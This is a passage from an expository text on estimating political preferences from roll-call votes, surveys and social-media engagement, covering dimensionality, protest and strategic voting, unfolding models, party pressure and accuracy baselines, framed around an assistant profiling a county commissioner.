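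## How many dimensions a person needs

A model may have enough dimensions to describe a population well but too few to describe one of its members. In *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, Gerrish and Blei (2012) fitted a single dimension to votes in the U.S. House of 2009–10 and correctly classified 98% of them. The same model got only 80.0% of Ron Paul's votes right and 83.3% of Baron Hill's. Paul was a Texas Republican who opposed foreign military involvement, and Hill was an Indiana Democrat who supported gun rights. A second dimension that fixed every error about Paul would barely change the 98%, because he was one of more than 400 members. An assistant advising the commissioner needs to be accurate about that one person more than about a population.

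### Why two methods count differently

Poole and Rosenthal concluded that one or at most two dimensions describe nearly all voting in Congress. Heckman and Snyder (1996), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, found more dimensions and concluded that issue-specific considerations matter a lot. Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011), in *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*, summarize Heckman and Snyder's result as usually at least five dimensions.

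Part of the disagreement comes from how each method treats chance. Heckman and Snyder let liking fall with squared distance, as Clinton and colleagues do, but they draw the random term from a uniform distribution, in which every value between −m and m is equally likely. If a member prefers yes to no by an amount v before the random term comes in, then

P(yes) = 1/2 + v/(2m), as long as v lies between −m and m

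Since v is linear in the member's position, the probability is too. Factor analysis, which breaks a table of data into a sum of linear components, can then estimate the positions quickly.

When votes are very predictable, straight lines fit them badly, and an analyst could easily mistake one dimension for several. In a legislature where members' positions and the midpoints of the votes are spread evenly along the same line, and nobody ever errs, one number per member and one per vote would reproduce the whole record. But each vote is a step, with everyone on one side of its midpoint voting no and everyone on the other voting yes, and it takes many linear components to approximate a set of steps. Component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variation, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second, 7% for the third and 4% for the fourth.

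In *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach*, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal simulated one-dimensional voting by 435 members on 1,000 roll calls, with uniform errors, and applied Heckman and Snyder's method. Between 16% and 24% of the estimated probabilities fell below 0 or above 1, and the method gave about the same percentage on real House votes. This shows that the linear model fits poorly, but not that all of Heckman and Snyder's extra dimensions are artifacts.

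The methods also set different standards for adding a dimension. Poole and Rosenthal mainly look at how many more votes it classifies correctly, while Heckman and Snyder keep every component that is statistically significant. Suppose a one-dimensional model gives each of 2,000 votes a 70% chance of being a yes. With a second dimension, the model finds that the chance is actually 80% for half of them and 60% for the other half. That difference is about ten standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. Yet both models predict yes every time, so both classify 70% of the votes correctly.

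No standard test shows which criterion is better. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, call the choice a judgment about how much of the record to treat as random. Adding dimensions can always explain more, and a legislature with M members never needs more than M − 1 to reproduce every vote. Four dimensions would therefore fit the votes of a five-member county board perfectly, whatever the commissioners believed.

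Both findings may be partly right. Leibon and colleagues group legislators with similar records, subtract each group's typical votes, and look for new groups in what is left. In the Senate of 2003–04, they first found essentially one dimension, which followed party, and then a weaker set of divisions that cut across party.

### How parties and agendas hide dimensions

Polarized parties can make almost any set of preferences look one-dimensional, even if party leaders never pressure legislators. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showed this by simulating legislatures of 101 members with between 1 and 20 independent issues. They moved the two parties' average positions apart on no more than four issues, had each legislator vote according to their own preferences, and applied NOMINATE to 525 roll calls from each legislature.

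A second dimension may add little even when the first misses most of the variation in people's positions. In an example with 15 issues and two parties of equal size, positions within each party vary independently across issues, with a variance of 1 on each. The party averages are 4 units apart on each of two issues and identical on the other 13. Positions then have a variance of 9 along the line joining the two averages and 1 in each of the 14 directions at right angles to it. That line accounts for 9/23 of the variation, or 39%. Each of the other directions accounts for only about 4%, but together they account for 61%.

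When the simulated parties did not differ, a one-dimensional NOMINATE model fit the simulated votes as well as it fits real Senate votes only if there were one to three underlying issues. When the party averages were 3 units apart, it also fit that well with 15 issues. In the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War, the party averages were about 3 or 4 units apart.

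Aldrich and colleagues found that analyzing each party separately largely removes this distortion in the simulations. They then analyzed Senate votes from 1945 to 2010 the same way. For all senators together, one dimension fits much better in recent decades than in the 1960s, but within each party the fit has hardly changed. They conclude that the overall fit improved because the parties moved apart, not because senators' preferences became simpler. This analysis has to discard votes on which a party was united, and it assumes that votes dividing a party reach the floor more or less at random. The results weaken the case for one dimension but don't establish how many there are.

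The agenda is often far from random. Suppose the commissioners disagree about growth and policing, and the chair's allies are split on policing. If the chair never schedules a vote on policing, the record will show only the disagreement about growth. Potthoff (2018), in *Estimating Ideal Points from Roll-Call Data*, reports that Dougherty, Lynch and Madonna (2014) found that blocking certain votes in Congress can hide additional dimensions. Members decide which bills to cosponsor before leaders choose what reaches the floor, and in the House of the mid-1990s those decisions showed three to five dimensions, more than floor votes did.

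Party discipline has a similar effect, because it makes members who would otherwise disagree vote together. Aldrich and colleagues cite Jeffery Jenkins's research on the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties and whose votes did not fit a simple, stable pattern. A nonpartisan county board may likewise need more dimensions than the U.S. Senate.

Combining votes on many subjects can also hide dimensions. Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl, in *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, analyzed individual bills and policy areas separately and found that most major ones involved more than one dimension. The extra dimensions did not appear when votes were pooled over a whole Congress.

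### Letting a position change with the issue

Gerrish and Blei keep one main position for each member and let it shift with the subject of the bill. If q₁ is the share of a bill's text that concerns issue 1, and z₁ is how far the member moves on that issue, then

P(yes) = L(α + β(θ + q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ + …)), where L(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Suppose the commissioner is at θ = 0.6 but has an adjustment of −1 on farm policy. For a measure that is 80% about farming, the commissioner's effective position is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the midpoint of the vote is 0, the adjustment moves the commissioner to the other side.

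The model uses 74 issues, based on subject codes that the Congressional Research Service assigns to bills. Each extra dimension therefore has a name, unlike dimensions estimated from votes alone. The model starts by assuming that most adjustments are close to zero, since members usually depart from their general position on only a few issues.

The adjusted model predicts votes on some bills much better than the one-dimensional model does. On a measure honoring AmeriCorps, a national service program, the one-dimensional model misclassified 31 of 408 votes and the adjusted model misclassified one. Across the whole House of 2009–10, however, the average log probability of a held-out vote rose only from −0.077 to −0.076, which is like raising the probability given to the actual vote from 92.6% to 92.7%. Shuffling the issues among the bills eliminated this gain, so it came from information about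 each bill's subject.

The adjustments matter more for unusual members. When Gerrish and Blei fitted the model to all the votes, it correctly classified 87.9% of Paul's votes, up from 83.8%, though they tested it on the same votes they had fitted it to. They also identified Don Young, an Alaska Republican whose main position was unremarkable but who regularly voted against naming post offices after people.

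The adjustments may not reflect values. The largest improvements were on procedural matters, such as when to adjourn, where members vote more strictly with their party. In preliminary checks, Gerrish and Blei also found little correlation between the adjustments and outside sources on members' positions.

### When opposite ends vote together

In the standard one-dimensional model, the probability of a yes always rises from one end of the line to the other, or always falls. The far left and far right therefore cannot both be likely to oppose a bill that the middle supports. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, allow for this by giving each bill a single location and using ordinary distance instead of squared distance:

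logit P(yes) = a + b − γd

Here a is the member's general tendency to vote yes, b is the bill's popularity, d is the distance between member and bill, and γ is how much distance matters. With a = 0, b = 2 and γ = 2, a member at the bill's location votes yes with probability 0.88, and a member two units away on either side votes yes with probability 0.12. This model can therefore use one dimension to fit a voting pattern that would require two in the standard model.

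Lee and colleagues applied a two-dimensional version to 451 members and 1,225 votes in the 118th House (2023–24). The first dimension separated the parties. The second separated the mainstream of both parties from the left-wing Squad and the hard-line Republican Freedom Caucus. Resolutions to withdraw troops from Syria and Somalia lay between those two groups, which had supported them against the party establishments. In Clinton and colleagues' model, the same members fell mostly along a single line, with little variation on the second dimension.

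Lee and colleagues used two dimensions because predictive gains shrank beyond that. Their model correctly classified 94.3% of the votes used in the estimation, compared with 94.2% for the standard model. But it did clearly worse on a held-out 20% of votes, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual vote) of 0.075, compared with 0.046. The map makes the factions easier to see, but an assistant predicting the next vote would do better with the standard model.

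### Citizens with mixed views

Ordinary citizens have no party leaders or voting records tying their positions together, and their views are less tightly bundled than politicians' views. The political scientist David Broockman, in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016), explains how this can make a one-dimensional score misleading. Someone with an extreme left view on one issue and an extreme right view on another receives a moderate score. Suppose three residents give their views on a scale from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right):

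| Resident | Health care | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Residents A and B have the same score, but only B is a moderate. An assistant that assumed a view of 0 on every issue would be right about B and off by three points on each of A's views. The average measures how consistently a person sides with the left or the right, not how extreme their views are.

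A second dimension would distinguish A from B. But if residents' views on ten issues were completely unrelated, describing them would take ten dimensions, one for each issue, and the model would no longer summarize anything.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse reported that views on different issues were more weakly correlated in a national sample of the public than among candidates for Congress in 1958. The average rank correlation between pairs of domestic issues was 0.23 among the public and 0.53 among the candidates. Between domestic and foreign issues, it was 0.11 among the public and 0.25 among the candidates.

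Converse also used interviews with the same citizens in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If opinions had been changing gradually, the longer gap should have weakened the relationship. Converse inferred that some people had firm opinions while many others answered almost at random.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder disagreed in *The Strength of Issues* (2008), arguing that much of the apparent randomness comes from relying on single survey questions, which measure opinions poorly. They averaged many questions on the same broad area, such as economic policy or moral issues, so that errors in single answers would tend to cancel out. The averages were much more stable over time than individual answers, and with enough questions they became nearly as stable as party identification.

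Converse's own figure shows how large this effect can be. Suppose any two questions correlate at r = 0.23, and only the opinion they share lasts from one interview to the next. The average of n questions then correlates with its later value at

r / (r + (1 − r)/n)

Reliability is 0.23 for one question and 0.86 for the average of 20. But a reliable average can still be a poor guide to particular views. Even a perfect measure of what these questions share would explain only 23% of the variation in the answers to any one of them.

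### How much of a citizen's views one dimension explains

The unexplained part could be noise, or it could be lasting opinions that don't follow the left–right line. Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan (2018) separated the two in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, using surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions more than once. On average across major issues, they divided the variation in answers as follows:

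| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Position on a single shared dimension | about 1/7 |
| Lasting views that the dimension does not explain | about 3/7 |
| Changes from one interview to the next | about 3/7 |

About four-sevenths of the variation is therefore stable. One dimension explained a quarter of that stable part, and two explained about half. A single dimension explained almost twice as much among people who knew a lot about politics as among those who knew little.

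A share of one-seventh is small but still useful. In the probit model from the first section, it corresponds to a β of about 0.41. On a question that divides the public evenly, someone one standard deviation to the right of average would give the conservative answer 66% of the time.

William Marble and Matthew Tyler argue in *The Structure of Political Choices* (2022) that researchers often confuse having many dimensions with having loosely connected views. They fitted models with different numbers of dimensions to politicians' votes and citizens' survey answers, then tested the models on held-out choices. The first dimension improved predictions much more for politicians than for citizens, and further dimensions added little for either group. On this evidence, one dimension is enough to describe how citizens' views on different issues are connected, but the connections are weaker than they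 are for politicians.

This conflicts with Lauderdale and colleagues' finding that a second dimension doubles the explained share. Potthoff also cites work by Carmines and colleagues that found two dimensions among citizens, one economic and one social. The difference may partly reflect the standard each study used, as it does in studies of Congress. A second dimension can explain real variation without changing many predictions. The choice of issues probably matters too.

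*Moderates* (2023), by Anthony Fowler, Seth Hill and colleagues, is more favorable to the single dimension. It estimates that roughly seven in ten Americans give answers that fit a left–right line, about one in five have real views that don't fit it, and the rest seem not to be paying attention.

Their method depends on which liberal and conservative answers a person mixes. Take four proposals with midpoints at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each with β = 1. A centrist at 0 has a 42% chance of answering yes, yes, no, no, but only a 0.04% chance of answering no, no, yes, yes. Both records are half yes and half no, but the second is strong evidence that the person is not a centrist on this line.

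These results are compatible with ideology explaining only a small share of the variation in people's individual answers, because the line can still fit people better than either alternative does. The disagreement is about who the moderates are. Broockman emphasizes people like resident A, while Fowler and colleagues find that many moderates are more like B. But Fowler and colleagues rely mostly on yes-or-no questions, which can show which side someone takes but often not how extreme the person's view is.

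One person's profile can improve most by including the lasting views that no shared dimension explains. In Lauderdale and colleagues' breakdown, two answers by the same person to the same question correlate at about 4/7 on the model's underlying scale. One earlier answer therefore explains (4/7)², or 33%, of the variation in the next. Even a perfectly measured left–right position explains only 14%. If the commissioner resembles the average respondent, the assistant could learn more about their views on the farm from one clear statement about keeping land in the family than from a very precise score based on two hundred votes on other subjects.

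## When public acts are strategic

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez belongs to the Squad, a group of left-wing Democrats in the U.S. House. She supports the Green New Deal and wants to abolish ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Yet Seo and colleagues point out that NOMINATE ranked her as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 116th House (2019–20). The ranking is plainly wrong, and it results from a few votes on which she and nearly all the Republicans opposed Democratic bills for opposite reasons.

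### How a few protests move an estimate

Suppose the House votes on 100 Democratic bills, and a member at position θ votes yes on each with probability Φ(−2θ), with liberals at the negative end. A member at −2 would vote no about once in 30,000 votes. If a very liberal member votes no on five of the 100 because the bills are too weak, the best-fitting position is about −0.82, where the predicted share of no votes is 5%. A moderate who voted no on five bills for going too far would get the same estimate.

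Jeffrey Lewis's *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* lists 13 roll calls that pulled the four representatives' estimated positions toward the center. On the most important one, a 2019 emergency spending bill, they were the only Democrats to vote no, along with all but three Republicans.

In an earlier post on Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores, Lewis explains that the defections had a large effect on the estimates because so few Democrats defected. If many liberals join the Republicans, the method estimates that the vote barely separates left from right (a β near zero), so the vote has little effect on anyone's position. For the same reason, the method correctly identifies Susan Collins, a Republican senator who often breaks with her party, as a moderate. Few votes divided left-wing Democrats from moderate ones, so little in Ocasio-Cortez's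 record moved her estimate back to the left.

The problem continued in the next Congress, when the Squad had six members. In *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, Fowler and Lewis (2026) found that a standard model ranked them between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House.

Some votes by Squad members look calculated. In May 2021, a bill to fund security at the Capitol passed 213 to 212, with every Republican opposed. Three Squad members voted no and three voted "present." If the three who voted "present" had voted no, the bill would have failed. Standard models treat "present" as a missing vote, so they lose this information.

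### Letting both ends vote no

One way to fix the estimates is to use a model in which people at both ends of the scale can reject the same proposal. In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) give the example of a survey statement that current enforcement of U.S. immigration laws is fine. Some people disagree because they find enforcement too harsh, and others because they find it too lax.

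Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use a model from psychology that splits each answer in two, so a person can disagree from below, agree from below, agree from above or disagree from above. The model gives each of the four a probability, then adds the two for agreeing and the two for disagreeing. The chance of agreeing peaks at one point on the scale and falls on either side. Psychologists call this an unfolding model, after Coombs's procedure. It needs only one more parameter per question than a standard model.

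The standard voting model, which has only two outcomes, cannot produce this pattern. Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, therefore add a third outcome. A yes still leads to the proposal at ζ, but a no can express a preference for the status quo at ψ₁ or for something stronger than the proposal at ψ₂. Members vote yes only if they like the proposal better than both. In the logistic version, from Lei and Rodriguez (2024), in *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data*,

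P(yes) = exp(−(θ − ζ)²) / [exp(−(θ − ζ)²) + exp(−(θ − ψ₁)²) + exp(−(θ − ψ₂)²)]

Suppose the commissioner's county has no protected buffers around its wetlands (ψ₁ = −1), a measure would create modest ones (ζ = 1), and some people want strict ones (ψ₂ = 3). The table compares the chance of a yes with and without the third outcome.

| Commissioner's position | Without strict buffers | With strict buffers |
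|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

If ψ₂ is very far away, its term disappears and the formula becomes the standard one. The model can therefore fit ordinary party-line votes as well as votes in which both extremes oppose the middle.

Lei and Rodriguez applied a version with normally distributed random terms to House votes from 1987 to 2022. It fit the votes better than the standard model in every Congress, even after adjusting for complexity, and it ranked the Squad among the most liberal Democrats in 2019–20. For example, in the first vote on the House's rules for that Congress, three moderate Republicans joined most Democrats in favor, while three Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, joined most Republicans against.

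Similar votes occur on courts, where liberal and conservative justices may dissent from the same decision for opposite reasons. Lei and Rodriguez found that an unfolding model also fit U.S. Supreme Court votes better than the Martin–Quinn model in most terms. For the last 40 years, though, the two models rank the justices in nearly the same order.

### Giving a vote its own shift

Seo and colleagues keep the standard model but allow exceptions. Each member has a separate shift, γ, on each vote:

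P(yes) = Φ(α + βθ + γ)

The shift γ should be zero for a sincere vote. Unrestricted shifts could explain any record, so the method adds a fixed penalty of λ²/2 for each nonzero shift, regardless of its size. Seo and colleagues recommend λ = 3, which makes the penalty 4.5.

The method looks for the estimates that maximize the record's log probability minus these penalties. A vote with probability P lowers the log probability by −ln(P), and a large enough shift removes nearly all of that reduction. If the other estimates stay fixed, a shift therefore raises the penalized log probability when −ln(P) is more than 4.5, which means P is below about 1.1%.

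In the earlier example, a "no" vote from a member at −2 has a probability of 0.003%, so a shift γ would account for it and the vote would no longer affect the member's estimated position. At −0.82, the same vote has a probability of 5%, and γ would stay at zero. The correction therefore works only if other votes keep the estimate far enough to the left that protest votes are improbable.

Seo and colleagues tested the new method on simulated votes by 395 members on 1,455 bills, in which four liberal members each cast 80 protest votes. The standard method placed these four more than 0.6 too far to the right, while the new one placed them within 0.2 of their true positions. In real votes, the new method moved the Squad and some hard-line Republicans toward the ends of the scale.

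| Member | Congress | Share of House to member's left, standard method | Share with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 116th | 47.5% | 3.2% |
| Ilhan Omar | 116th | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| Rashida Tlaib | 116th | 43.9% | 4.5% |
| Ayanna Pressley | 116th | 40.5% | 4.3% |
| Thomas Massie (Republican) | 116th | 75.5% | 98.9% |
| Cori Bush | 117th | 48.6% | 0.5% |

Seo and colleagues prove that the data identify members' positions, apart from the scale's direction, if strategic voting is confined to a minority of members and a minority of votes. With I members and J votes, at most I/2 − 1 members may ever have a nonzero shift, and at most J/2 − 1 votes may contain one. A single strategic vote counts a member toward the limit. The limit is 216 members in a House of 435, but only one commissioner on a five-member county board. If either body holds 200 votes, at most 99 may contain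 shifts. The method might still work outside these limits, but the proof no longer applies.

### A surprising vote may still be sincere

A vote that fits the model badly is not necessarily insincere. The member may have disliked the bill for a reason the model leaves out, or the vote may be a fluke. Lei and Rodriguez (2024) found that allowing for larger random influences improved the unfolding model's fit in all four Congresses they tested. They suggest that these influences might explain some of the votes in which both ideological extremes seem to oppose the middle.

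The two repairs also give the same votes different meanings. In the unfolding model, a no vote from Ocasio-Cortez is evidence that she is far to the left, while in Seo and colleagues' model, the vote provides no evidence about her position once a shift accounts for it. Both methods rank her among the most liberal members, so the ranking cannot show which interpretation is right.

The choice of model can change an assistant's estimate of the commissioner's values. If the commissioner voted against modest wetland buffers, the vote might count as evidence of strong concern for wetlands under an unfolding model but have no effect on the estimate under a model with shifts. The meeting minutes could help more than either model if the commissioner gave a reason.

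Seo and colleagues checked their method against Lewis's 13 roll calls, treating them as known protests, and it flagged nine. On the other four, enough other members also voted unexpectedly that the Squad's votes did not stand out. But Lewis had selected all 13 because NOMINATE gave the Squad's votes a low probability. The check therefore shows that many of the same votes are unexpected under both models, which is weak evidence that the votes were insincere.

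Fowler and Lewis use a narrower definition of protest. In their model, it can happen only when at least 90% of the majority party votes yes and a member of that party votes no. Each majority member has a personal probability ρ of protesting on such votes. If p is the chance of a yes based on the member's position alone, then

P(no) = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − p)

The probability that a particular no vote was a protest is ρ divided by this total. Suppose ρ is 0.05. If a very liberal member would otherwise vote no 0.1% of the time, the probability that a no vote is a protest is 0.98. For a moderate who would otherwise vote no 40% of the time, the probability is 0.12. In 2021, Jared Golden, the most moderate House Democrat, was the only one to vote against expanding background checks for gun buyers, and the model classifies that vote as sincere.

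The personal ρ also allows two members at the same position to have different chances of voting no, while an unfolding model gives them the same chance. Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee both have very liberal records, but Ocasio-Cortez has cast many protest votes and Lee has not.

With this correction, the Squad's six members are among the seven most liberal in the 117th House. Fowler and Lewis designed the model with the Squad in mind, so this result is not much of a test. Comparing the positions with donation-based ones is a better test. Within the majority party, the corrected positions correlate more closely with the donation-based ones than the standard positions do in 20 of 21 Congresses. They also did better than Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's unfolding estimates in seven of ten Congresses. This is good evidence that the corrected positions are more accurate, although it does not show why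 any particular member voted no.

Fowler and Lewis estimate that fewer than one in 500 House votes since 1889 was a protest, and in most Congresses correcting for protests hardly changes anyone's position. But even rare protests could exceed Seo and colleagues' limit. The estimates imply about 800 protest votes per 1,000 roll calls, or about three for each of the roughly 250 majority members. If members protested at similar rates, roughly 240 of them would cast at least one protest vote, more than the 216 that the proof allows.

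### Voting with the next vote in mind

Members may also vote for an option they dislike because of what will happen next. Political scientists call this sophisticated voting. This could happen in the wetland example if the board first votes on an amendment to make the modest buffers strict, then votes on whether to adopt the resulting measure or leave things as they are.

Suppose the five commissioners are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.5. Modest buffers would pass the final vote 3 to 2, but strict ones would fail 1 to 4. The two commissioners who want no buffers can therefore try to defeat the measure by voting to make it stricter. The table shows the votes on the amendment.

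| Commissioner's position | Everyone sincere | Only the two opponents of buffers strategic | Everyone strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | No | No | No |
| 0.8 | No | No | No |
| 2.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amendment | Fails 1–4 | Passes 3–2 | Fails 2–3 |
| Final result | Modest buffers | No buffers | Modest buffers |

If everyone is strategic, the vote still divides the board neatly along the line, so a spatial model could recover the right order from the votes. But anyone who judged the commissioners by the amendment's text would get their positions backwards, because the opponents of buffers voted for the strictest ones and the strongest conservationist voted against them. A language model that reads descriptions of bills could easily make this mistake.

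If only the opponents are strategic, the commissioners at both ends vote together against those in the middle. An unfolding model could fit this vote well, but its explanation would be wrong, because the commissioners at −1.5 and −0.5 do not prefer strict buffers to modest ones.

Joshua Clinton and Adam Meirowitz argued in *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model* (2001) that analysts should use the order of votes in their estimates. The option that wins one vote is usually also an option in the next, which limits where the options can lie. They showed that ignoring this can distort both the estimated positions and the estimated number of dimensions. A model can also treat each vote as a choice between the final results it would lead to. In the wetland example, the amendment vote becomes a choice between no buffers and modest buffers, which explains everyone's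 strategic vote.

This requires knowing what each member expected the others to do, which a county board's agenda doesn't show, though it is usually public. There is some evidence that members of Congress pay attention to how others will vote. Fowler and Lewis cite a 2018 study in which Jörg Spenkuch and colleagues found that the order in which U.S. senators vote affects their choices. One would expect this if some senators consider whether their own vote will decide the outcome.

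### Party pressure

Party leaders can also change how members vote, but it is hard to tell pressure from agreement. In *Where's the Party?* (1993), Keith Krehbiel pointed out that members who share the same preferences will vote together even if their leaders do nothing. High party unity is therefore weak evidence of discipline. To find an effect of party, a researcher has to compare members who have the same preferences but belong to different parties, using a measure of preferences that party pressure has not affected.

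James Snyder and Tim Groseclose proposed a way to measure party influence on votes in Congress in *Estimating Party Influence in Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (2000). They reasoned that party leaders have little reason to pressure members when the result is not in doubt, so they estimated members' positions from lopsided votes. They then tested whether party helped to explain close votes after accounting for those positions. It often did, especially on procedure, budgets and taxes, but rarely on moral issues such as abortion.

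The same approach might help separate the board chair's influence from the commissioner's own preferences, which an earlier example could not do. If the chair lobbies only when a vote will be close, lopsided votes should be better evidence of what the commissioner wants. But members can also cast protest votes at little risk when the outcome is lopsided. Fowler and Lewis estimate that protest votes have changed the result of only two House roll calls since 1889. An analyst who excludes close votes to avoid the effects of party pressure may therefore end up with a larger share of protest votes.

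In *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress* (2001), Nolan McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal disputed the size of the party effect. They gave each party its own midpoint on every roll call, so that a Democrat and a Republican at the same position could vote differently. This improved the fit only marginally. They also argued that Snyder and Groseclose's method exaggerates the influence of party.

But McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal did find signs of party discipline in how members' estimated positions moved when they switched parties. θ may therefore already include party pressure. This does little harm when predicting a member's votes while the pressure lasts. It is a bigger problem for advice on a private matter like the farm, where party leaders have no say.

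### Votes that nobody records

Some legislatures record how each member voted only when someone requests it. Whoever asks may want to embarrass an opponent, discipline a colleague or display the party's unity, so the recorded votes can differ systematically from the rest. In *Off the Record* (2006), Clifford Carrubba and colleagues compared the European Parliament's recorded votes with all the votes it held over a year and found that the recorded ones were not a representative sample.

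Suppose the commissioner votes to protect land in 50 of 100 cases. A rival asks for a recorded vote in 30 of them, including 25 in which the commissioner sided with a developer. The record shows the commissioner protecting land 17% of the time instead of 50%. Recording more votes at the rival's request would not correct this, and a spatial model cannot detect the missing cases.

Legislators can also request votes that reveal little about their policy views. Any member of the U.S. House can demand a vote on approving the Journal, the official summary of the previous day's proceedings. Lei and Rodriguez note that the House held 472 such votes between 1991 and 2016 and that none failed. They describe the voting patterns as very idiosyncratic and give little weight to how well a model fits them.

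Absences can be strategic too. Members of the House miss only about 3–5% of votes, so treating their absences as random probably adds little error. The risk is greater on a small board, where a commissioner might leave the room to avoid voting on one controversial rezoning, and that vote would have been unusually informative about their values.

### Preference falsification

Economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. According to Kuran, a person taking a public position weighs how much they would like the result, how others will treat them, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly.

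Suppose a commissioner privately wants a new warehouse for the jobs it would bring, but most neighbors hate the idea. A post supporting the warehouse would barely affect whether it gets built. If the commissioner values honesty at 1 and counts the neighbors' anger as a loss of 2, the commissioner will stay quiet or post against it. A deciding vote on the board, however, determines the result. If getting the warehouse is worth 3, the commissioner will vote for it despite the anger, since 3 + 1 − 2 is greater than zero. Other things being equal, a deciding vote that angers people is therefore better evidence of what someone wants than a post that has little effect on the outcome.

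Kuran used this idea to explain why the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many citizens had hidden their opposition, and each person who went public made it safer for others to do the same. Public behavior can therefore change quickly even if private preferences have hardly changed.

Combining several public sources may not solve this problem. The commissioner's votes, donations and posts may agree because the same neighbors can see them all. Positions based on votes, donations and Twitter follows correlate highly, so these acts have something in common, but that could partly be a shared public image. The same concern applies to Fowler and Lewis's comparison with donations, since donors also respond to a politician's reputation.

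A profile built from falsified preferences could predict public acts well but still fail when the commissioner asks an assistant for advice in private. The neighbors' opinions may matter much less in that conversation, although the commissioner would have to live with their reaction to an actual sale.

### Likes, replies and amplified posts

People plan much less before clicking on a post than before voting on a bill, but their clicks can be misleading in a similar way. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 U.S. users of X. The users reported how important each of the 19 Schwartz values was to them and installed a browser extension that collected posts from two feeds. One feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, while the other, "For You," shows posts that X's algorithm selects.

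The posts people liked and reposted reflected their stated values, as did posts from the accounts they followed. The posts they replied to matched those values less well. The posts the algorithm was most likely to amplify correlated negatively with users' stated values, meaning they tended to express values the users ranked low.

In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers explain that people often reply to posts that clash with their values, and that X's algorithm gives a reply much more weight than a like. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions in the study, but with enough weight, a few replies can outweigh many likes. Suppose a user likes 93 posts that each score +0.5 for alignment with their values and replies to seven that each score −0.5. The average is +0.43 if every interaction counts equally, but −0.10 if a reply counts as much as 20 likes. A system that learned from the weighted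 average would infer that the user wants posts they object to.

The mismatch was greater for Democrats than for Republicans, so a profile inferred from all engagement combined could be less accurate for one group of users than for another, even if the same formula is used for everyone.

The error in these results comes from treating a reply as approval of the post, much as a standard voting model treats a protest vote from the left as agreement with the right. The results do not show that people reply insincerely. Someone who argues with a post about paving over wetlands may be expressing exactly what they value. A system might avoid the error by reading the text of the reply, or by treating likes and replies as separate kinds of evidence.

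Stated values have the weaknesses of any questionnaire, so it also helps to ask people about particular posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, asked users about both the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected and the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more tweets that were angry or hostile to the other political side, and these made users feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them.

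Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have favored tweets from the user's own political side. Some of the users' stated preferences may reflect a wish to avoid disagreement more than a considered judgment about what is worth reading. Still, asking users about a post captured something that their engagement did not. If the commissioner spends an evening arguing with a developer online, asking them once whether they want to see more of the developer's posts might be more informative than all of their replies.

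## Testing a profile on choices it has not seen

A sincere vote and a strategic one look the same in a list of votes, so researchers mostly judge a profile by how well it predicts held-out choices. The result depends heavily on which choices they hold out and what they compare the predictions with.

### Accuracy and its baselines

Suppose a model predicts how 100 people will vote on a measure and makes 10 errors. Its accuracy is 90%, which could be very good or worthless. If the vote splits 60–40, a rule that everyone sides with the majority would make 40 errors. If it splits 90–10, the same rule would make only 10, as many as the model. Political scientists therefore often report the proportional reduction in error (PRE):

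PRE = (baseline errors − model errors) / baseline errors

For the 60–40 vote, this is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. For the 90–10 vote, it is (10 − 10)/10 = 0.

When an analyst scores predictions about one person, the natural baseline is that person's usual answer. If the commissioner voted yes on 180 of 200 measures, always predicting yes produces 20 errors. A model with 93% accuracy makes 14, so its proportional reduction in error (PRE) is only 0.30.

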